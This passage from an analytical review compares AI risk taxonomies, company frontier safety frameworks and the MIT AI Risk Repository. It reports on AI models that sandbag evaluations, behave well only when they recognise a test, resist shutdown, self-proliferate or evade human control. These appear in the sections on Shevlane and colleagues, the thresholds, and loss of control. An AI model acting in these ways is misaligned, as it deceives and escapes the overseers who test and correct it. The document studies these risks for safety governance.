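A taxonomy of risks is of limited use to developers who can't test for them, so the team also surveyed the available tests. They collected every safety evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023 that had been applied to a generative AI system and had published results. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of these evaluations tested the capability layer, 9.1% the human interaction layer and 5.3% the systemic impact layer.

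"Capability" in these figures means anything that evaluators measure in the model alone, including whether it draws nurses as women, so the figures don't show that dangerous capabilities were well covered. Rauh and colleagues extended the survey to mid-December 2023 and more than 200 evaluations. They found 95 on representation and toxicity, of which 23% measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. Coverage was especially thin for malicious use, human autonomy and socio-economic harm. The list of harms now included weapon development, but in one of the areas with the fewest published tests. The survey could not count any private tests that companies may have had.

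The three layers themselves suit catastrophic misuse quite well. In the canal example, an evaluator would first check whether the model's malware works, then whether an unskilled attacker gets further with the model than without it, and finally whether the canal's operators could detect the intrusion and keep ships moving.

Other researchers have since developed the two outer layers with advanced AI in mind. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", based on the malicious tasks that a person and an AI system can accomplish together. According to the paper, evaluators still concentrate on isolated model outputs, which suggests that the gap had not closed by March 2026. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) addresses the outermost layer by measuring how resilient a society is.

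That outermost layer is the hardest to use for catastrophes. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system's direct effects may be unknown until it is deployed, and suggest using forecasts or comparisons with similar technologies until then. An economist studying AI's effect on wages can correct a forecast when data arrive. But waiting for data on an event that would kill many people means failing to prevent it, so evaluators have to rely much more on the forecast.

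### A shared framework

Under the heading "Toward a shared framework for AI safety", Weidinger and colleagues argue that their sociotechnical approach "accommodates" the concerns of both ethics and safety researchers. They write that the two communities had grown apart partly because they disagreed about how soon harms would arrive. Generative AI was now narrowing the difference in timescales, they argue, and the risks each community studied came from similar technology.

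Whether these categories can represent catastrophic risks depends largely on the DeepMind researchers' claim that a risk area stays the same as AI becomes more capable, while its form changes. Bias fits this description. It was a known problem in older language software and became more complex in generative systems, but an analyst can trace it from one to the other.

Loss of control fits less easily. A gradual loss of control through dependence could be said to begin with users who trusted chatbots blindly and to grow as institutions hand over larger decisions. That account doesn't cover an agent that evades shutdown, since its operators may not have trusted it at all, and a 2021 language model that could only return text showed no obvious early version of this problem. The "extreme" risks that the section mentions, dangerous information and new types of cyberattack, both fit existing entries,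 so the claim of a shared framework is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepMind put the idea into practice. Teams from several disciplines tried to foresee harms before release, and staff monitored real incidents to check those predictions and find harms the teams had missed. Monitoring of earlier models had suggested that users would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so evaluators paid particular attention to answers on those subjects. DeepMind assessed both established harms, such as privacy violations, and emerging ones, such as AI-assisted production of biological weapons.

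It is sensible to use the two methods together, because forecasts can cover harms that have not happened yet and can be corrected as incidents occur. A company can learn about bad medical answers from thousands of conversations, but it can't wait for a biological attack to test its forecast, so it has to rely on near misses and controlled experiments instead. DeepMind's organization also remained partly divided, with one council for responsibility and safety in general and another for extreme risks, although the evaluators found that most of their methods and infrastructure worked for both.

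### After the several years

The summer of 2021 was more than five years ago, so "several years in the future" has arrived on any ordinary reading. Weidinger and colleagues wrote then that code from language models needed human curation to run smoothly. By 2025, companies were selling agents that write programs, run them and fix the errors themselves. In March 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* described models that can "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in public evaluations to conceal dangerous capabilities. Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 list has an entry for deception aimed at evaluators.

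When such an exclusion expires, the list stays the same unless somebody revises it. In 2023, DeepMind's researchers revised theirs to include dangerous information and weapon development, but not uncontrolled agents. Other people reuse the categories without the limitations section. The MIT AI Risk Repository started from the taxonomy but added a category for AI systems that pursue their own goals. Rao and colleagues reused the six areas unchanged, with no category for technical failures.

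An exclusion would stay useful longer if it were based on a condition instead of a period. The team could have left out uncontrolled agents until a model in a test copied itself to another computer or hid an action from its operators. Future readers could then have checked whether the exclusion still held. DeepMind later used capability thresholds, which work in roughly this way, in a separate policy for extreme risks.

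## Extreme-risk frameworks inside AI companies

DeepMind published its policy for extreme risks in May 2024. A year earlier, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, had argued that developers should test their models for the ability to cause disasters. Developers already tested for bias, toxicity and false statements, and the paper proposes extending these methods to much larger harms. Its 21 authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of them, Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins, had also co-written DeepMind's 2021 harm taxonomy, so at least some of the people who proposed a separate scheme for extreme risks had helped create the older one.

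### From harms to dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risks as those that would be extremely large in scale, even relative to how widely a model is used. Their examples are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, and serious disruption of the social and political order. Such disruption includes war between states, a marked decline in the quality of public debate, and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. The last two would both fit under societal harms in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. By this definition, some extreme risks are very large versions of harms already in the older taxonomies.

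Shevlane and colleagues remove most of that overlap when they set their scope. They exclude structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, and risks from models that do important tasks badly. They consider both important but think new tests of models would add little, because structural risks depend on so much outside the model and existing accuracy tests already deal with incompetence. Their scope therefore depends as much on what a test can reveal about a model as on the size of the harm. The chatbot that gives a feverish child the adult dose would be out of scope even if it poisoned tens of thousands of children.

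Within that scope, the paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. DeepMind's 2023 list of harms has entries close to only some of them.

| Dangerous capability | Example | Nearest entry in DeepMind's 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Security threats |
| Deception | Keeping up a believable lie | Fraud, but not lies told to the developer |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Convincing people to do things they otherwise would not | Manipulation |
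| Political strategy | Planning how someone could gain political influence | Influence campaigns, in part |
| Weapons acquisition | Helping someone to build a biological weapon | Weapon development; dangerous information |
| Long-horizon planning | Adapting a plan of many steps when obstacles arise | None |
| AI development | Building new AI systems with dangerous capabilities | None |
| Situational awareness | Telling a test apart from real use | None |
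| Self-proliferation | Breaking out, earning money and renting computers to run more AI systems | None |

The four capabilities with no counterpart are not harms, because a model could have all of them without hurting anybody. They matter because they could help an AI system evade supervision or speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems. A list of capabilities therefore covers an agent that has escaped but not yet done any damage, a case that Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy could not classify.

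Shevlane and colleagues also separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. In the Panama Canal example, testing the malware is a dangerous capability evaluation, while an alignment evaluation would check whether the model refuses to help the attacker and whether it would ever do something similar without instructions. Alignment evaluations also check whether models resist shutdown, seek power or collude with other AI systems. As a rule of thumb, they recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities are enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are wrong. Good alignment results do not change that classification, but a developer would need them before releasing the model.

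The researchers expected alignment to be much harder to test than capabilities. A model might state that it has no objection to being shut down and still resist when it has a real opportunity. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only during the test. This helps explain why the companies' frameworks rely mainly on capabilities.

### What the thresholds are

Twelve companies had published extreme-risk frameworks by late 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists them in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version since 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth since 2024. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

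| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "Severe", with a lower level called "significant"; no figures | "Severe": thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Catastrophic": for example, existential threats or the destabilization of global systems |
| Misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber attacks | Chemical and biological weapons, both known and novel |
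| AI development and loss of control | Stealth and situational awareness; accelerated or automated AI research | AI self-improvement | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| What a threshold triggers | At the upper level, a safety case, approval before release and a recommended level of security | At "High", safeguards against misuse and theft; at "Critical", stronger safeguards | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry |

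Google DeepMind sets a threshold by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need. For weapons of mass destruction, a model reaches the "critical capability level" if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

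Staff test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. They also set a slightly lower "alert threshold" in case a later version reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company releases the model only after an internal governance body accepts the argument. It also recommends a level of security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

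In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. The company now distinguishes two levels of severity, more than its harm taxonomies did. But it does not define "severe" in deaths or dollars, so outsiders can't easily check where the boundary between the two levels lies.

One tracked level explicitly covers loss of control. A model reaches it when it is stealthy enough, and can work out enough about its own situation, that the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind ranks this level below "severe", treating it as the point where the danger may begin. It expects the risk to become severe if models can also greatly accelerate or automate AI research. The level is based on what a model could do and provides no way to describe how much control people have actually lost.

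OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Other capabilities that might cause severe harm go on a list of "Research Categories" while OpenAI develops ways to assess them. In April 2025, that list included autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging in tests. Most of the capabilities closest to loss of control were therefore under study but had no threshold.

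Anthropic's thresholds are more quantitative. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold for automated AI research is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. That threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further.

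Even with figures like these, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In July it clarified that a steady overall rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the beginning of runaway acceleration, and that other factors might keep cancelling out AI's contribution. On this reading, a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing the threshold.

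### Who can delay a release

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

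*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But the new version gives outsiders more to check. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with dated safety goals. One goal was to develop an automated method of finding jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that matched or beat everyone who took part in the company's public bounty scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

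The companies also differ in how clearly they say who is responsible. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and a separate oversight body must also approve it. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the framework, calls its governance section thin. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the responsible team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

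On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its framework's Critical threshold for cyber attacks. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, making it the first model the company had put at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

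OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the threshold's practical effects, which included extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools and a new system that checks training runs for signs of unauthorized access or data theft. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

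OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the threshold, but it also cited a recent security incident involving the website Hugging Face. It had previously monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework. After the 2025 revision, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also pointed out that OpenAI set Critical thresholds without specifying how it would respond to them. OpenAI was therefore still working out some of its safeguards when it developed a model that needed them.

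Anthropic's most recent delay also went beyond its thresholds. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, discusses the company's decisions under the heading of voluntary actions. Anthropic had stated in its policy that it might pause in cases the policy does not cover. Such freedom is useful in an emergency, but outsiders can't rely on it as they could on a rule.

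### The rules for ordinary harms

Each company deals with most other harms outside its extreme-risk framework. Google DeepMind refers to Google's AI Principles and its wider safety practices. Anthropic leaves them to its Usage Policy, which limits what customers may do, and to its research on societal impacts. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as well as rules for users and a team that investigates misuse. The separation extends to lobbying. OpenAI (2026), a policy agenda, puts the safety of young people and the safety of frontier models under separate headings, and covers deepfakes under society's resilience to AI.

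Extreme-risk frameworks and usage rules rely on different evidence. For extreme risks, staff test a model's capabilities before release and reason about what an attacker could do with them. Companies mostly apply usage rules after release, when investigators can examine actual violations. This is close to the difference between anticipated and documented harms, although Google DeepMind also considers how frequent and severe related incidents have been when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

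Extreme risks and sociotechnical harms differ more in their power to delay a release. All three frameworks describe abilities that should change how a company releases a model. None contains an equivalent for discrimination or privacy, since those are outside their scope. But Google DeepMind notes that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter safeguards than its framework requires, so a model that passes the framework could still fail another review.

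In practice the two sets of rules depend on each other. Anthropic recommends that developers keep amateurs from making biological weapons by restricting what their models will do or by quickly detecting violations of usage policies. Staff who enforce everyday rules may therefore also help prevent a catastrophe. For when AI can automate research, Anthropic also recommends an internal usage policy with controls strong enough to bind even the company's chief executive.

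### Manipulation changes sides

The boundary between sociotechnical harm and catastrophic risk is uncertain, as OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion shows. OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented this as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

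In contrast, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months later. AI News' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* describes this as the most significant change in that revision. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulating the public, but it looks for a tendency to manipulate users when it assesses whether a model might sabotage its work.

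Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagree partly about how much the speed of a harm should matter, so they could classify manipulation differently even if they agreed on every fact about it. Google DeepMind accepts that harm from manipulation would build up more slowly than harm from other misuse, and that society can defend itself. It therefore argues against very expensive security, but keeps manipulation in its framework. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is immediate or irreversible. That may be why it does not track persuasion, although persuasion is also hard to measure.

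Each choice has a drawback. OpenAI's investigators can learn from real influence campaigns, which are better evidence than a laboratory exercise. But no threshold requires OpenAI to test for persuasiveness, so they will learn about a sudden jump only after release unless someone chooses to test for it. Google DeepMind has a threshold, but needs a way to measure whether a model has reached it. According to Shevlane and colleagues, researchers there were working on this in 2023 with a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Doing well at this game is weak evidence that a model could change how people vote. A better test would have to study people over many conversations, in what Weidinger and colleagues call the human interaction layer.

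The companies have reclassified other risks in their frameworks. Anthropic originally had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. In 2024 it turned this into a checkpoint that prompts further tests, because it no longer thought the abilities it had in mind justified stronger safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged an exploratory category for misalignment into its category for AI research. Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological threats in a critical threshold, while OpenAI in 2025 treated them only as a research category. The three companies build similar products, so these differences probably reflect judgements about evidence and plausibility more than differences between their models.

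### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded all twelve companies' documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

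Risk identification is one of the four parts of the score. Stelling and colleagues looked at whether a company classifies the known risks that apply to its models, searches for unknown ones, and models how each risk would lead to harm. One way to search for unknown risks is open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave without a fixed idea of what they will find. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and a company that combined the best practices of all the companies assessed would have scored 47%.

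Most companies scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks. They tended to start from fixed categories, such as weapons and cyber attacks, with no process for finding other risks. Shelby and colleagues had warned that a list of harms can narrow its users' imagination, and the same applies to a list of catastrophes. Google DeepMind has since described in more detail how it identifies risks. It draws on internal risk taxonomies and outside research, and continues to look for new areas of severe risk. A broad taxonomy of harms could help companies identify risks, even if nobody uses it to set thresholds.

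Stelling and colleagues also found that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Safeguards against loss of control were especially undeveloped, and companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. The frameworks cover loss of control better than harm taxonomies do, but a company can name a risk and set a threshold for it without knowing what to do when a model reaches that threshold.

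The scores have several limitations. SaferAI graded documents, which may describe more or less than a company actually does. It checked whether commitments were present more than whether they were good, and it based its criteria on an earlier framework by some of its own staff. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both revised their policies since, so their scores apply to older versions. The law may also discourage companies from making precise or extensive commitments, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

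### Should the schemes be separate?

The best argument for separate schemes is that they make companies act. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 forum post by someone who helped METR develop the idea, recalls that the aim was to create "forcing functions". A rule against training a model with a certain ability until certain safeguards exist gives a company's staff a deadline, which a list of twenty types of harm does not. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, instead of adding every obligation it faces.

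However, clear triggers don't require a separate scheme. A company could refuse to release speech recognition software until its error rate for Black speakers was within a few percentage points of its rate for white speakers. That rule would be easier to test than most thresholds for catastrophe. Such rules are possible for ordinary harms, though companies may have commercial reasons not to write them.

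The need for secrecy is a better reason to keep some work on extreme risks separate from work on other harms. Shevlane and colleagues point out that publishing the results of tests of a model's weapons-related capabilities could encourage new weapons programmes, and that attackers could train their own models on the test data. Bias researchers need to publish their results, because the people affected can't challenge results they never see. This difference justifies separate publication rules, but it is less clear that it justifies separate lists of risks.

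Critics of separation can point to harms that neither scheme covers. Shevlane and colleagues count a serious decline in public debate as an extreme risk, but they leave structural causes out of scope. A company following this approach would look for one very persuasive model and could miss millions of slightly misleading conversations across many products, none of which breaks a usage rule or crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's tracked levels narrow the gap for harms that are large but not severe. So far the company has set them only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, not for manipulation or cyber attacks.

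Harms below the thresholds may also lose priority, because a team that can delay a release will get more attention from executives than one that can't. Anthropic states in its policy that it also considers other risks important. This is a statement of intent, and the documents don't show how any of the companies divides its staff or money. Stronger evidence would be a written rule for when an ordinary harm, such as a high rate of dangerous medical advice, would delay a release.

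## The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository is a public database created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It gathers risks of every kind from other people's lists and puts them under one classification, whereas companies keep their extreme-risk frameworks separate from their rules for ordinary harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, describes how the researchers took 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them.

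The MIT team began with DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks, tried to fit risks identified by others into it, and recorded the changes it needed. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy needs a similar test.

### Collecting the lists

The team wanted to fix inconsistent vocabulary. One writer may use "privacy" to refer to a model leaking its training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance. People also give different names to the same risk.

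On 4 April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and seven preprint archives. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to mention AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They also had to include one term from each of two groups: "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Including "risk" and "AGI" brought up writing on catastrophe that Shelby and colleagues' search terms had probably missed.

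The search and the follow-up of citations produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them promising papers first. They stopped once the software no longer found anything relevant, and accepted 43 documents. The search found 21 of these, citations led to 13, and experts suggested nine. By December 2025, people had recommended another 122 documents, and the team had accepted 31 of them. The keyword search therefore found fewer than a third of the 74 accepted documents, and the rest depended on citations and on whom the team consulted.

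Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This definition includes risks that have not yet caused harm and risks from systems still in development. They excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk, so the repository omits many specialist papers on bias and presumably many on loss of control.

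Each "risk" in the database is a category or subcategory from an existing list, worded as closely as possible to the original. The figure of 1,725 therefore includes a great deal of repetition. For example, DeepMind's 2021, 2022 and 2023 lists count as three documents, although each later list revises the previous one. Writers often list the risks that appear often in the repository, but this is weak evidence that those risks are likely or serious.

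### From six areas to seven domains

The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers code their data with an existing framework, look for themes in whatever does not fit, and change the framework to accommodate them. They repeat this until everything relevant has a place. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences all the later analysis.

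They chose the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy because it was widely cited and unusually comprehensive, and had already been revised several times. The paper's supplement records three rounds of changes.

| Round | Risks coded | What did not fit | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Failures of AI systems, attacks on them, races between developers, and weak governance | A seventh area, "AI system capability & safety"; new entries for security, races and governance failure |
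| 2 | Another 100 | Risks from AI other than language models | Broader labels; no separate entry for lethal autonomous weapons |
| 3 | The remaining 577 | "AI pursuing its own goals" mixed what systems do with what they can do | A separate entry for dangerous capabilities; short definitions throughout |

The first hundred risks showed that the list of harms lacked a whole area. The first draft of the new area went beyond catastrophe, covering AI systems that pursue their own goals, systems that fail because they are not good enough, systems that nobody can interpret, the possible rights of sentient AI, and autonomous weapons. The supplement doesn't record how many of the hundred risks failed to fit the original list, or how many of those concerned loss of control.

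The team needed a new category for AI systems that pursue their own goals, but it could cover catastrophic misuse by widening an existing one. DeepMind's 2022 list had an entry on help with code for cyber security threats, which the researchers expanded in the first round to include cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm. They later added autonomous weapons, since they attribute most of the risk from these weapons to deliberate human decisions.

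In the third round the researchers put behaviour and capability under separate headings, one for AI systems that work against their developers' intentions and the other for abilities such as persuading people or obtaining weapons. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes eight of the nine abilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list, and the longer description adds the ninth, strategic planning. These rounds left 23 subdomains. The team has since added one for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding to fix prices.

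The published version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the first six domains still closely follow DeepMind's structure. If the team had started from a list of catastrophic risks, it might have ended up with six domains for those risks and a seventh for discrimination and privacy. The same 1,725 entries could have fit, but catastrophes would have been divided into more categories and everyday harms into fewer.

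### Sorting risks by cause

Slattery and colleagues found that some lists classify outcomes and others classify causes, and they could not merge the two. So they built a second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, based on a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on pathways to dangerous AI. Yampolskiy asked whether an AI system becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happens on purpose, by mistake, because of the environment, or through the system's own development. After three rounds of revision, the team's taxonomy consisted of three questions.

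| Question | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%; humans 38%; other or unclear 20% |
| Is the outcome intentional? | Intentional 35%; unintentional 35%; unclear 30% |
| When does it arise? | After deployment 62%; before 13%; both or unclear 25% |

An analyst can use this second classification to record details that Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy could not capture. In the example of attackers who use AI to release a pathogen, those details are that humans caused the disaster, that they intended it, and that the model was already in use. The coders attributed 76% of the risks in the subdomain for weapons and mass harm to humans and classed 85% as intentional. For AI systems pursuing their own goals, they attributed 74% of the risks to the AI.

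The timing question also helps describe an agent's escape during internal testing, before anyone outside the company is affected. The repository's coders took deployment to mean use by end users, not only by developers, so they would classify the escape as a pre-deployment risk.

The requirement to name either a human or an AI as the cause is less satisfactory. An AI agent that seeks power has developers who trained it, managers who approved its release and perhaps an operator who ignored a warning. Slattery and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson's work on safety engineering and acknowledge that their scheme simplifies such cases. These cases go under "other" only if the original document describes the interaction between the people and the AI, which few documents do.

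The paper nonetheless suggests that regulators could use these shares to choose their methods, requiring training for risks that come from human decisions and setting technical standards for risks that come from AI systems. The shares are too weak a basis for that choice because they reflect how writers phrase entries in lists. A writer who blames "the AI" for a biased decision may have left out the people who chose the data.

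### What each document covers

The supplement also records which of the 24 subdomains each document mentions. This is the most direct evidence available on what harm taxonomies leave out. Besides the taxonomies that Shelby, Weidinger, Shevlane and Chin worked on, the repository includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, and a much broader 2024 catalogue by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues.

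| Document | Subdomains, of 24 | Weapons and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues, 2023 | 10 | No | No | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 13 | Yes | No | No |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
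| Chin, 2025 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gipiškis and colleagues, 2024 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy has no entries in the AI system safety domain, which also includes ordinary malfunction and lack of transparency. Conversely, neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Shevlane and colleagues have an entry on discrimination, privacy or accidental misinformation. No document covers all 24 subdomains, and the typical one covers eight.

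These counts need careful interpretation. Shevlane and colleagues cover only two subdomains because nearly all the dangerous capabilities they list fall into one, while discrimination and toxic content are split across three. Because the scheme grew out of a list of harms, it makes lists of harms look broad. A subdomain also counts as covered if a single entry falls within it. DeepMind's 2023 list is counted as covering AI systems that pursue their own goals, perhaps only because its summary mentions circumventing human control.

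Across all the documents, 63% mention unfair discrimination, 60% weapons and mass harm, 49% AI pursuing its own goals, and 26% dangerous capabilities. The AI system safety domain as a whole appears in 78%, more than any other domain. Much of that figure comes from mentions of systems that are unreliable or perform poorly, so it does not mean that nearly all the documents list loss of control.

The coverage table also suggests that the literature is less sharply divided between discrimination and misaligned AI than the well-known taxonomies make it seem. Of the 72 documents that the team could code, 45 mention unfair discrimination and 35 mention AI pursuing its own goals. About 20 mention both, which is close to what chance would produce if the two topics were unrelated. However, the repository favours general surveys because the team left out most papers on a single kind of risk, and specialists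 may well be more divided.

A list can therefore include both sorts of risk, and many already do. Lists that rely on documented harms do this less well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two documents, added that December, that classify real incidents. One, by Li and colleagues, analyses 499 incidents involving generative AI and covers 15 subdomains, including cyberattacks and weapons. The other, by Stanley and Lettie, analyses 135 incidents involving chatbots and covers six. Neither has an entry for AI pursuing its own goals or for dangerous capabilities.

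### Capabilities among the harms

Slattery and colleagues describe their domains as a classification of outcomes, meaning specific hazards and harms, but several subdomains are neither. "Dangerous capabilities" describes what a system can do, "competitive dynamics" describes why a company might neglect safety, and "governance failure" describes why no one prevents this. Any of these could lead to a pandemic, which would belong under weapons and mass harm.

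The overlap is worst between weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) try to explain the boundary in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later study with many of the same researchers. They place a harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from misuse, misaligned goals or accident. They concede that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

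The coders had to assign each risk to the single most relevant subdomain, even though the domains are not mutually exclusive, so the coverage figures depend partly on judgement. Some documents about AI-assisted weapons probably count towards the 60% for weapons but not the 26% for dangerous capabilities. Another coder might have read individual entries differently and counted those documents under both.

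Loss of control has the opposite problem, because it has no subdomain of its own. The paper's introduction names it as one of the areas the domains cover, but a user has to look for it in several places. An AI system that resists shutdown comes under "AI pursuing its own goals", while the ability to copy itself to other computers comes under "dangerous capabilities". An organisation that hands decisions to AI to keep up with its competitors comes under "loss of human agency and autonomy", which also covers people who let an assistant make everyday choices for them. The table therefore doesn't show how much attention loss of control gets, and adding up the subdomains would include a lot of other material.

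It is also unclear whether other people would sort the risks the same way. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed some with colleagues, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would agree. In an early trial, reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 decisions about which documents to include, but this is weak evidence that they would agree on where to put a risk.

About 13% of the 1,725 entries received no domain because they lacked detail or did not describe a risk. The paper gives "damage to political and economic institutions" as an example of an entry that was too broad to code. That phrase could refer to a minor scandal or to the collapse of a state, so the entries without a domain may include vague descriptions of very large harms.

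### Severity ratings

The database has no field for severity or likelihood. An expert who reviewed the Causal Taxonomy suggested recording both because they matter for policy, but the team left this for later work. Entries about cheap malware and nuclear weapons can be in the same subdomain with nothing to show which is worse.

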